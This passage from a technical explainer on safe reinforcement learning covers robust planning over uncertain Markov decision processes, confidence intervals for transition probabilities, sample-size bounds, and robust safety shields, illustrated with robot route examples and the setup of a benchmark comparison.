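where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the permitted error ε therefore takes about four times as many samples. For ε up to 1, no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. This is what it means for the method to be minimax optimal. The result holds for any sufficiently accurate planning algorithm, so the user can choose the fastest one available.

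A sample can be large enough to find a good policy but too small to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. A good policy requires only accurate expected values, and errors in many small probabilities can largely cancel out in these averages. The proof is difficult mainly because the policy depends on the same data as the model. Agarwal and colleagues get around this with auxiliary models in which the process can never leave one chosen state, so the samples taken in that state no longer affect the result.

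This guarantee allows an error of ε. That is acceptable for reward, because a policy worth slightly less than the best one is still good, but a strict safety limit allows no error. In the two-route example, the best policy has a crash probability of exactly 0.05, and the plug-in plan has the same crash probability under its estimates. Its true crash probability is therefore about as likely to be above the limit as below it. More data makes the violations smaller but not much rarer. Even with 10,000 samples per route, about half of all data sets lead to a violation, though usually by less than 0.2 percentage points.

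Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, found that planning on estimates is still efficient under constraints if small violations are acceptable. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion for online learning. If no violation is acceptable, Vaswani and colleagues plan against a stricter limit than the real one to leave room for estimation errors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same technique for long-run averages.

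In the two-route example with 10,000 samples per route, planning for a limit of 0.045 reduces the share of unsafe policies from about half to 0.4%. The robot takes the fast route on about 70% of trips instead of 80%, which lowers expected reward by about 0.4. A smaller margin would sacrifice less reward but require more accurate estimates. Each additional percentage point of permitted risk adds 0.8 to expected reward here, so a policy that stays within 0.1 of the best reward can leave a margin of only 0.00125. Vaswani and colleagues explain that strict constraints need more data because a small error in the estimated constraint can rule out the best policy and cause a much larger loss of reward.

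The right margin depends on how uncertain the estimates are. With 100 samples per route, even a planning limit of 0.03 is not strict enough. In 14% of data sets, the fast route has at most 3 crashes, and the robot then takes it on every trip.

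## How does planning for the worst model in a set give a guarantee?

A robust planner accepts a policy only if it stays within the crash limit in every model that the data leave plausible. If the true model is one of them, the policy also stays within the limit in the real environment.

### From intervals to a guarantee

The argument has four steps:

1. For every transition, the planner uses the counts to compute a lower and an upper bound that enclose the true probability P(s, a, s') with probability at least 1 − τ.
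2. If the model has ψ transitions, the probability that at least one of the ψ intervals misses its true value is at most ψτ. Setting τ = δ/ψ makes this at most δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are therefore correct at once. The true model then belongs to the uncertainty set, which contains every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals.
4. If a policy has a crash probability of at most p in every model in this set, it also has a crash probability of at most p in the true one.

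The second step uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent, which matters because the intervals for one action come from the same samples, and a sample that counts towards "arrived" cannot count towards "crashed".

Splitting δ over more transitions widens each interval only slowly. Suppose a warehouse model has 1,000 states, four actions and five possible next states for each state and action, giving 20,000 transitions. Then δ = 0.05 leaves τ = 0.0000025 for each transition, and with large samples each interval is about 2.4 times as wide as a single 95% interval. If the support is unknown, all four million combinations of state, action and next state need intervals, and the factor rises to about 2.9.

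In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker split δ this way and assign the interval from 0 to 1 to every transition of an unsampled action. The planner must then assume that an untried action could lead with certainty to any next state, including a crash.

The first three steps concern only the data and the true model, so they hold whatever policy the planner chooses. The planner can therefore compare any number of policies on the same data and pick the one with the highest reward without weakening the guarantee. This solves the selection problem from the previous section, where the plug-in method almost always approved one of 20 unsafe actions. With 20 intervals at an overall confidence of 95%, even an action with no crashes in 50 samples has an upper bound of 12.5% on its crash probability. This is far above the 2% limit in that example, so the robust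 planner rejects all 20 actions.

The same reasoning applies to reward. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) derive a confidence region from an observed history and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With at least the chosen confidence, the policy's true performance is no worse than this worst-case value.

### Finding the worst case

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models, so the planner cannot check them one by one. Instead, it treats the problem as a game against an imagined opponent, called nature or the adversary. After each action, nature picks the most harmful distribution that is plausible given the data.

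Let U(s, a) be the set of plausible next-state distributions after action a in state s, and let β̂(s) be the smallest crash probability that the agent can guarantee from s against this opponent. It satisfies

β̂(s) = 1 if s is bad

β̂(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in U(s, a) of Σ μ(s') β̂(s') otherwise, with the sum over next states s'

The right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator, which differs from the operator for a known model only in the maximum over μ. As before, the correct solution is the smallest one, and the planner can approximate it by value iteration. Each round now includes an inner problem of finding the worst distribution for every state and action.

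When intervals define the set, the upper bounds for the next states usually add up to more than 1, so the worst model cannot use all of them. The survey by Suilen and colleagues gives a fast method for expected reward, which works for crash risk if the order of the states is reversed. The planner first gives every next state its lower bound. It then goes from the most dangerous next state to the least dangerous, raising each one's probability up to its upper bound until the remaining probability is used up.

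The icy ramp from the known-model section shows one such step. If the robot drives on, its true probabilities are 0.02 for crashing, 0.5 for sliding back and 0.48 for arriving. Suppose the planner knows only the intervals below, and the ramp's current value in the iteration is 0.05.

| Next state | Current value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
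| Ramp | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Arrived | 0 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to assign. "Crashed" gets 0.03 of this and reaches its upper bound. "Ramp" has room for 0.10 but gets only the remaining 0.08, which brings it to 0.53. "Arrived" stays at its lower bound. The ramp's new value is 0.04 + 0.53 × 0.05 = 0.0665, and further rounds bring it to 0.04/0.47, or about 0.085, roughly twice the true minimum of 0.04. The robot could also reverse into the yard, but driving on is still better if the yard's crash probability may be as high as 0.14.

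Other kinds of set need a different inner calculation. An L1 set, for example, limits the total absolute difference between a plausible distribution and the estimate. If that limit is 0.06, the worst distribution in the set moves 0.03 of probability from "arrived" to "crashed". If the estimates equal the true values, the ramp's worst-case risk would be 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) uses sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

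### Why the choices have to be independent

The robust Bellman operator uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This gives the correct answer only if the distribution at one state and action does not restrict which distributions are possible at the others. A set of models with this property is called rectangular. With two routes, for instance, the plausible pairs of crash probabilities fill a rectangle, because any plausible value for one route can occur with any plausible value for the other.

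Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the recursion gives the true worst-case value for rectangular sets. In these sets, the worst next step can be combined with the worst continuation from every state that may follow, so the worst case over a whole trip breaks down into many small problems, one for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui had independently written down a similar recursion, but Iyengar points out that they did not prove that its solution was the robust value.

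Rectangularity also lets nature pick a different distribution each time the agent returns to a state, although the true probabilities are fixed. According to Suilen and colleagues, this freedom does not change the optimal worst-case value if the agent and nature both use rules without memory. On the ramp, the same distribution is worst at every attempt, so switching between distributions would not make the result any worse.

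Suilen and Pérez (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that, for discounted rewards and rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, a planner can compute the worst-case value of a given deterministic, memoryless policy in polynomial time. It can also find the best policy in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. Whether this is possible when the discount factor is part of the input remains open. A polynomial-time algorithm for that case would also settle a long-standing question about parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs.

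Treating uncertainties as independent can make a plan too cautious. Suppose a spill has made one of two corridors slippery, but it is unknown which. The robot's crash probability is 0.09 in the slippery corridor and 0.01 in the other. If the robot chooses a corridor by tossing a fair coin, its crash probability is 0.05 whichever corridor is slippery, which meets a limit of 0.05. A set that treats the corridors independently also includes a model in which both are slippery. Every policy then has a worst-case crash probability of 0.09, so the planner finds no safe policy. Any certificate based on this larger set would still be valid, because the set contains the true model, but the planner has discarded the information that only one corridor is slippery.

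Planners can handle this kind of coupling efficiently when it stays within a single state, the set is convex and nature chooses before the coin toss. Coupling between states is much harder. Suppose an unknown humidity level raises the crash risk in some rooms and lowers it in others. The level must be the same throughout the building, and the worst level for one room may be harmless in the next, so the worst cases for individual rooms don't combine into a possible model.

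Wiesemann and colleagues proved that for general coupled sets, even calculating the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore find a nearly exact answer in time polynomial in the problem size and the number of digits of accuracy.

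Planning for the worst model can be NP-hard even when the set contains only two models, as Li (2025) showed in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Evaluating one policy is easy, because the planner can try it on both models. Finding the best policy is hard among those that do not randomise and depend only on the current state and time.

Planners therefore often replace a coupled set with a larger rectangular one, which can make the worst case more pessimistic. Li and colleagues note that the statistically smallest confidence sets are often coupled, so planners who make this replacement often give up the smallest set. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce the added pessimism for models in which several transitions depend on the same unknown parameters.

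### The two routes with a robust planner

In the two-route example, the true crash probabilities are 0.06 for the fast route and 0.01 for the slow one, and the limit is 0.05. The required overall confidence is 95%. Each route has only two outcomes, so an interval for the crash probability also determines the interval for arrival. This leaves two intervals, each with τ = 0.025. The bounds below come from Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard exact method for proportions, with an error probability of 0.0125 on each side.

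If the fast route has an upper bound of f and the slow route an upper bound of s, the worst plausible model has exactly these crash probabilities. A policy that takes the fast route with probability x is therefore acceptable if

s(1 − x) + f x ≤ 0.05

The table shows the result when the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities.

| Samples per route | Upper bound, slow route | Upper bound, fast route | Largest share of fast trips | True crash probability | Expected reward |
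|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.136 | no certified policy | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0790 | 51% | 0.036 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.0655 | 71% | 0.045 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.0107 | 0.0617 | 77% | 0.049 | 9.1 |
| Known model | 0.01 | 0.06 | 80% | 0.050 | 9.2 |

With 100 samples per route, the data contain one crash on the slow route and six on the fast one. Even the slow route could have a crash probability as high as 0.062, which is above the limit, so the planner cannot certify any policy, although the slow route's true crash probability is well within the limit. If the slow route had shown no crashes, its upper bound would have been 0.043 and the planner could have certified it. About 37% of data sets show no crashes on the slow route.

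With 1,000 samples, 10 slow crashes and 60 fast crashes, the upper bounds are 0.0196 and 0.0790. The condition gives

x ≤ (0.05 − 0.0196) / (0.0790 − 0.0196) ≈ 0.51

With the same data, the plug-in method would take the fast route on 80% of trips, which leaves no margin for estimation errors. The robust plan has a true crash probability of 3.6%, and its expected reward is about 1.2 lower than that of the known-model optimum.

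The risk of a false certificate is below 5% in this example, because only an upper bound that is too low can lead to an unsafe plan. This happens with probability at most 1.25% for each route, or 2.5% in total. A planner that gave all four transitions separate intervals would have to use τ = 0.0125, which would reduce the share of fast trips with 1,000 samples from 51% to 48%.

### The robust shield

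When the rewards are known, a robust planner can solve for one safe policy. For agents that still have to learn the rewards, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended the budget shield to uncertainty sets.

As in the known-model version, the agent starts with a violation budget of p and chooses action probabilities x(a) and next budgets at each step. Here it can choose a different next budget v_a(s') for each action a. With a current budget of y, the shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

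- v_a(s') ≥ β̂(s') for every next state s';
- Σ_a x(a) · [max over μ in U(s, a) of Σ_s' μ(s') v_a(s')] ≤ y.

These are the known-model conditions with β̂ in place of β and the worst plausible distribution in place of the true one. In the two-route example with 1,000 samples, they again limit the fast route to 51% of trips.

Suppose the robot is on the icy ramp with a budget of 0.10 and the intervals given earlier. If it drives on, "crashed" needs a budget of 1 and "arrived" needs 0. The budget w for sliding back must satisfy 0.04 + 0.53w ≤ 0.10, so w can be at most 0.113. This is above the required minimum of 0.085, so the robot may drive on. Its budget can rise after it slides back because the first attempt used some of the risk without causing a crash.

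The safety proof uses the same induction as before. If the true distribution lies in U(s, a), the true expectation of the next budget is at most the worst-case expectation, which is at most y. The probability of a violation within any number of steps is therefore at most the starting budget p.

By the soundness theorem for an unknown MDP, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety limit in the real environment whenever the learned sets contain the true probabilities. The sets contain them with probability at least 1 − ψτ, so the guarantee holds with at least that probability. It covers the agent's behaviour during training as well as the final policy. The agent can train for any number of episodes without increasing the error probability, because δ applies only to the samples that the planner used to build the shield.

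The planner can build the shield only if β̂(start) ≤ p. The two-route example with 100 samples per route and one slow crash does not meet this condition. Once the shield exists, the agent always has at least one acceptable choice, whatever it has done under the shield so far.

The shield uses the worst case only for safety, so the agent can learn from the rewards it actually receives instead of assuming the lowest possible ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that with an exact β̂, the best policy under the shield performs as well as the best policy that is safe for every model in the uncertainty set, so any loss of reward comes from the uncertainty sets.

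### How much reward the caution costs

A common objection to robust planning is that it prepares for a very unlikely combination of errors, in which every transition has its most harmful plausible probability at once. The union bound also makes each interval wide. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that their method is conservative when samples are few, but their near-optimality theorem shows how the loss of reward shrinks as the sets become smaller.

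The theorem compares the best policy under the shield with the best safe policy in the true MDP. If rewards have a discount factor γ and never exceed Z in absolute value, the loss is at most 2Z/(1 − γ) times

e/(e + p − β̂(start)) + γᵀ + (Tη + d)/(κ + Tη + d)

Here β̂ is the value that the shield actually uses, and the bound holds for any number of steps T, so the best T gives the tightest result. The other symbols have the following meanings:

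- e is the numerical error in β̂, as in the bound for a known model.
- η is the largest distance between a true next-state distribution and any distribution in the learned set. The distance is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event.
- d is the largest difference between the exact robust risk and the smallest true risk in any state.
- κ is the robust slack, or the margin by which the safest policy beats the limit in the worst plausible model.

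Each of the three terms corresponds to a source of lost reward. The first is the approximation of β̂, which more computation can reduce. The second is the switch to the safest policy after T steps. Switching later loses less reward because of discounting, but it gives model errors more time to build up. The third is the gap between the learned sets and the true model, which more data can reduce.

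The last term has the form that results from mixing two policies. Suppose the best policy for the true model could exceed the limit by u in the worst plausible model, while the safest policy stays κ below the limit. If the agent uses the safest policy with probability u/(κ + u) and the other policy the rest of the time, the worst-case risk is exactly at the limit. With 1,000 samples per route, the 80:20 plan has a worst-case crash probability of 0.067, so u is 0.017, and the slack κ is 0.030. The agent must use the slow route instead of the 80:20 plan 36% of the time, which leaves 64% of 80%, or 51%, for the fast route.

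When total reward has no discount and never exceeds B in absolute value, the bound takes a simpler form:

2B · [e/(e + p − β̂(start)) + ηH/(κ + ηH)]

H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps until the trip is either in violation or certain to stay safe. This version also requires every model in the learned set to have the same support. In the two-route example, H is 1 and B is 10. With an exact β̂, the theorem limits the loss to 7.7 for 1,000 samples, 2.6 for 10,000 and 0.8 for 100,000. The actual losses in the table are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The bound is several times too high because it allows for a difference of 20 between the rewards of the two policies, while the actual difference between the 80:20 plan and the slow route is 3.2.

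As the number of samples for every state and action increases, η and d approach zero, and the loss disappears provided that the safest policy has some slack in the true model. If the limit were 0.01, the slow route would meet it exactly, leaving no slack, and its upper bound would stay above 0.01 in almost every data set, however large.

The result also requires that, if the safety model groups several real states into one, the history in that model still determines the real history. Soundness does not need this condition.

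For larger models, the theorem is more useful as a proof of convergence than as an estimate of the loss. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a general value for H that grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, including the memory needed for the safety rule, and a minimum-probability parameter of 0.1, H is 10/0.1¹⁰, or 100 billion steps. A bound based on that value guarantees nothing about the reward unless the gap η is extremely small.

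## How many samples does one transition need?

In the two-route example, the robust planner could not certify any policy with 100 samples per route, but with 100,000 it earned nearly all of the known-model reward. The number of samples a planner needs depends on how quickly the interval for each transition shrinks.

Each time the planner samples action a in state s, it reaches s' with true probability q = P(s, a, s'). Let n be the number of samples, k the number that lead to s', and q̂ = k/n the observed frequency. The samples must be independent, and the planner must fix n in advance, because checking the data repeatedly while sampling requires wider confidence intervals.

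The coverage of an interval method is the probability that its bounds enclose q. The union bound in the previous section works only if the coverage is at least 1 − τ for every transition, whatever its true probability is. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) sets the same requirement and points out that many common methods reach 1 − τ only on average over all values of q. That is not enough for a safety certificate, because the true crash probability may be one of the values with low coverage.

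### Three intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval:

q̂ ± √(ln(2/τ) / (2n))

The interval's width depends only on n and τ, so it is the same for a rare crash as for a fair coin flip. The planner then cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count k. Its upper bound is the value of q at which k or fewer successes would have probability τ/2. Its lower bound is the value at which k or more successes would have probability τ/2. Software computes both from the Beta distribution:

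- lower bound = B(τ/2; k, n − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0
- upper bound = B(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k), or 1 if k = n

Here B(x; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) variable is below with probability x. Statisticians often call this interval "exact", although its coverage is usually higher than 1 − τ.

The Wilson interval approximates the distribution of the count by a normal distribution. A continuity correction widens it slightly, because a count can only be a whole number. If z is the 1 − τ/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, the corrected bounds are:

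- lower bound = [2k + z² − 1 − z√(z² − 1/n + 4k(1 − q̂) + 4q̂ − 2)] / (2(n + z²))
- upper bound = [2k + z² + 1 + z√(z² − 1/n + 4k(1 − q̂) − 4q̂ + 2)] / (2(n + z²))

The table compares the three for 1,000 samples and τ = 0.025, the values from the two-route example.

| Interval | 10 successes in 1,000 | 500 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.057 | 0.453 to 0.547 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0043 to 0.0196 | 0.464 to 0.536 |
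| Wilson with correction | 0.0047 to 0.0206 | 0.464 to 0.536 |

The choice between Hoeffding's bound and the Clopper-Pearson bound makes little difference for a frequency near one half, but for a rare crash it can determine whether the planner can certify a policy. With 10 crashes in 1,000 trips on the slow route, Hoeffding's upper bound is above the limit of 0.05, so the planner could not certify any policy. With the Clopper-Pearson bound, it could take the fast route on 51% of trips.

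### Intervals with too little coverage

The textbook method is the Wald interval, q̂ ± z√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n). If the sample contains no crashes, q̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the point 0. This happens in 37% of data sets with 100 samples of the slow route, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Wald interval's coverage as particularly erratic and advises against the method for general use.

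The Wilson interval without the correction is much better on average. According to *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), its mean coverage is 95.3% for a nominal 95% and a sample size of 20. But if the true probability is 0.0088, the coverage falls to 84%, because a single success in 20 samples puts the whole interval above the true value, and this happens in about 16% of data sets.

The problem gets worse when the planner divides a small δ among many transitions. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 transitions, each interval can be allowed a failure probability of only 0.005%. For a transition with a true probability of 0.00005, the plain Wilson interval from 1,000 samples fails with probability 4.9%, about a thousand times the permitted rate.

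The continuity correction reduces this error but does not remove it. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft list the corrected Wilson interval among the valid methods. However, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which the same three researchers co-wrote, classifies it as unsound because its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when q is close to 0 or 1. For example, with 1,000 samples and a permitted failure rate of 0.005%, the corrected interval fails with probability 1.4% if the true probability is 0.000014.

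In these Wilson examples, the lower bound is too high, which is dangerous when the rare outcome is the safe one, such as a robot regaining its grip just before a ledge, because the planner then overestimates the chance of recovery. If the rare outcome is a crash, the error is harmless because the worst case depends on the upper bound.

Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals have sufficient coverage for every q. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends the Wilson interval for most practical work and Clopper-Pearson when it is essential to be conservative. It also warns that Bayesian intervals have zero coverage for some combinations of n and q. Budde and colleagues reviewed tools for statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of an event by simulating a system many times. Many of the tools produced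 incorrect results more often than their stated error rates, often because they relied on normal approximations.

### The number of samples for a given width

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a simple formula for the sample size. For any c > 0, the probability that the observed frequency is too high by at least c satisfies

Pr(q̂ − q ≥ c) ≤ e^(−2nc²)

The same bound holds for a frequency that is too low by at least c. The probability of an error in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2nc²). To keep this at or below τ, the planner needs

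n ≥ ln(2/τ) / (2c²)

where c is the half-width of the interval.

Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions, and every estimate must be within 0.01 of the true probability, with an overall error probability of δ = 0.05. Then τ = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and ln(2/τ) = ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6. Dividing by 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 gives about 53,000 samples for each state-action pair. The same samples can be used to estimate the probability of each of the pair's next states, since every sample shows whether that next state occurred. If every pair has two possible next states, there are 500 pairs, and the whole model needs about 26.5 million samples.

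The table shows how the number per pair changes, with δ = 0.05 throughout.

| Transitions in the model | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 18,400 | 1.8 million |
| 1,000 | 530 | 53,000 | 5.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 875 | 87,500 | 8.8 million |

Making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many samples, but a model with a thousand times as many transitions needs only about 65% more samples per pair. This is because the number of transitions enters the formula only through a logarithm, as does the overall error probability δ. At c = 0.01, each tenfold increase in the number of transitions adds about 11,500 samples per pair, and so does reducing δ from 5% to 0.5%.

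No method can avoid the growth with 1/c² in the worst case. Kueffner and colleagues proved this by comparing two coins, with probabilities of heads ½ − w and ½ + w. An interval whose width never exceeds w cannot contain both values, so anyone with such an interval could tell the coins apart. Information theory shows that the minimum number of tosses needed to do this reliably grows with 1/w². This minimum is only about 1,300 samples in the example with 1,000 transitions, so a better method might still reduce the number of samples by a constant factor.

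### How much the better intervals save

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured this constant factor on models from the benchmark library of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, and on a model of a Mars rover. They calculated how many samples it would take to learn every transition probability to each of 100 levels of precision between 0.0001 and 0.1, with δ = 0.1. Their baseline divided δ equally among the transitions and used Hoeffding's inequality.

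Both the Clopper-Pearson interval and the corrected Wilson interval reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. The average was 1.28 for Clopper-Pearson and 1.29 for Wilson, a saving of about 22%. This saving comes only from the choice of interval, and Meggendorfer and colleagues saved more by using the structure of the models.

The two binomial methods save a smaller share of the samples when the model has more transitions. For narrow intervals around a frequency of one half, they need about z²/(4c²) samples, so Hoeffding needs 2 ln(2/τ)/z² times as many. This ratio is 1.92 for a single transition at 95% confidence, 1.29 if the planner divides δ = 0.05 among 1,000 transitions, and 1.18 for a million. In the example with 1,000 transitions, Clopper-Pearson would need about 41,000 samples per pair instead of Hoeffding's 53,000.

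These comparisons all assume the worst case, an observed frequency of ½. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the intervals are widest at this frequency, so a planner that fixes n in advance has to allow for it. Crashes are usually much rarer, and then Clopper-Pearson has a far greater advantage over Hoeffding. At τ = 0.00005 and an observed crash frequency of 0.01, an upper bound of 0.02 takes about 2,800 samples with Clopper-Pearson and 53,000 with Hoeffding.

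A planner can use some of this advantage without knowing the crash rate beforehand. Budde and colleagues describe a valid two-step procedure. The planner uses part of the error probability to compute a rough interval for the crash rate from a first sample, then calculates the main sample size for the least favourable value in that interval.

A fixed half-width can also be the wrong target for rare events. An error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.5 but ten times the size of a crash probability of 0.001. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends defining the margin of error relative to the probability.

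### When the sample contains no failures

The bound is especially simple if no sample ends in a crash. Suppose the true crash probability is u or higher. The probability that n independent trials are all free of crashes is then at most (1 − u)ⁿ. If this is at most τ, the planner can conclude that the crash probability is below u, with error probability τ. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln(1 − u)

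For u = 0.05 and τ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 clean trials give a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of at most 5% on the crash rate. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses half of the error probability for the lower bound, so it needs 72 clean trials for the same upper bound.

For small u, the required number is close to ln(1/τ)/u, which is about 3/u at 95% confidence.

| Bound on the crash rate | Clean trials, τ = 0.05 | Clean trials, τ = 0.00005 |
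|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 194 |
| 1% | 299 | 986 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,899 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99,030 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 9.9 million |

Making the bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. With the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, it would take a hundred times as many. That inequality would require 600 clean trials for a bound of 5% and 1.5 million for a bound of 0.1%.

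An action that satisfies the limit can still fail the test. If its true crash rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a crash. A test of 93 trials can allow one crash and still establish a bound of 5% at 95% confidence, and an action with a 1% crash rate passes it with probability 76%. The engineer has to choose the longer test beforehand, because adding 34 trials only after seeing a crash in the first 59 would give an unsafe action a second chance to pass.

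### When the support is unknown

Trials without a crash lower the upper bound on the crash probability, but never to zero. After a million such trials, the bound is still 3 in a million. A Clopper-Pearson interval therefore cannot prove that a transition is absent, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note.

Over 100 steps, a crash probability of at most 3 in a million per step adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the risk. But if a robot repeats such a step forever, any positive crash probability makes an eventual crash certain, as with the repeatedly tossed coin in the first section. An interval from 0 to 3 in a million includes positive probabilities, so a robust planner must assume a risk of 1.

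A planner that is given the support can avoid this. If the support doesn't include a crash, the planner sets the crash probability to exactly zero without any samples. It also has fewer transitions to estimate. The warehouse model from the previous section then needs 20,000 intervals instead of four million, which lowers Hoeffding's sample size from 94,000 to 68,000 per pair for δ = 0.05 and c = 0.01.

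*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) makes a weaker assumption, that the learner knows how many next states each action has but not which ones. Once the learner has seen that many different next states, it knows the full support. This can take many samples if one of the states is rare. If a next state has probability 0.001, the learner needs 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

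### The minimum-probability rule

The usual remedy is to assume a known minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. The learner adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the outcomes it has seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left for any other outcome, so none can exist. This conclusion is correct whenever all the lower bounds are, so it holds at their joint confidence.

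Suppose the robot takes the fast route 1,000 times, with 940 arrivals and 60 crashes, and does not know whether it could also get stuck. Each of the three outcomes gets a Clopper-Pearson interval with τ = 0.01, so all three intervals are correct with probability at least 97%. The lower bounds are 0.918 for arriving and 0.042 for crashing, which sum to 0.960. If p_min is 0.05, the sum exceeds 0.95, so the robot cannot get stuck. If p_min is 0.01, the sum would have to exceed 0.99, which takes about 15,000 samples at the same frequencies. A p_min of 0.001 would take about 1.5 million.

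These numbers grow so fast because the rule depends on precise estimates of the common outcomes. If the learner has a list of all possible next states, it can instead check the interval for each unseen one. In the example, getting stuck occurred in none of the 1,000 trips, so its upper bound is 0.0053. This is below a p_min of 0.01, which leaves zero as the only possible value. The rule based on the sum of lower bounds is still useful without such a list.

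Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of the error probability, for example half, to learn the support and the rest to estimate the probabilities. If the number of states is also unknown, the learner can divide the first part further, using half of it for the first 1,000 states it discovers, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on. The total error probability then stays within the allowed amount however many states there are.

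### Where a minimum probability could come from

The value of p_min has to come from outside the sample. The smallest observed frequency cannot be used instead, because an outcome that has not appeared may be rarer than all those that have.

The assumption is easiest to justify for systems that people have designed or written down. Ashok and colleagues point out that, for a model in PRISM's modelling language, one can read the bound off the code without constructing all the states. For other systems, the bound has to come from knowledge of the field, such as the limits on reaction rates mentioned in the first section.

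In experiments, researchers often know the true model and can use it to choose a suitable minimum transition probability. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) assumes a minimum of 0.01 for most of its test environments, but 0.0001 for a model of sepsis treatment, because the smallest transition probability in that model is about that size. The paper assumes a known support and needs the minimum for a different reason, to keep the lower bounds of observed transitions above zero. A hospital that learned such a model from patient records would not have a true model to base the minimum on.

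Setting p_min too low increases the number of samples needed, but setting it too high can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the true probability that the fast route leaves the robot stuck is 1 in 1,000 per trip. About 37% of data sets with 1,000 trips would then contain no case of the robot getting stuck. With p_min = 0.05, the learner would usually conclude from these data sets that getting stuck is impossible. The stated 97% confidence does not cover this error, because it applies only if the assumed minimum is correct.

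## What happened when the three approaches were run side by side?

In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the three ways to plan by building a shield from each kind of model and training a learning agent under it. They ran robust planning both with and without knowledge of the support, which gave four shields:

- The known-model shield is their budget shield from 2025, built from the true transition probabilities.
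- The maximum-likelihood shield uses the same construction with observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities.
- The robust shield with known support uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for the transitions that can occur.
- The robust shield with unknown support also has to learn from the data which transitions can occur, given a minimum transition probability.

### The six environments

The comparison used three tasks, each in two versions. In media streaming, the agent fills a data buffer and loses reward whenever the buffer is empty. At each step, a packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7. The fast action adds a packet with probability 0.9 and the slow action with probability 0.1, but the agent may use the fast action at most 50 times in 100 steps. The other version replaces this limit with a randomly changing danger level, which tends to rise under the fast action and fall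 under the slow one.

In the gridworld, the agent looks for coloured goals on a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and 10% of the time it takes a different action from the one it chose. The second version lets the agent step on a bomb if it then reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more step. In Pacman, the agent collects coins while a ghost moves towards the agent with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks another direction at random. Slippery Pacman adds the gridworld's 10% chance of a wrong move.

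| Environment | States in the safety model | Violation | Limit p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | More than 50 fast actions | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | 2,222 | Danger level above 20 | 0.5 |
| Gridworld | 225 | Stepping on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Gridworld with medic rule | 4,950 | Bomb without a medic visit in time | 0.01 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | Meeting the ghost | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | Meeting the ghost | 0.5 |

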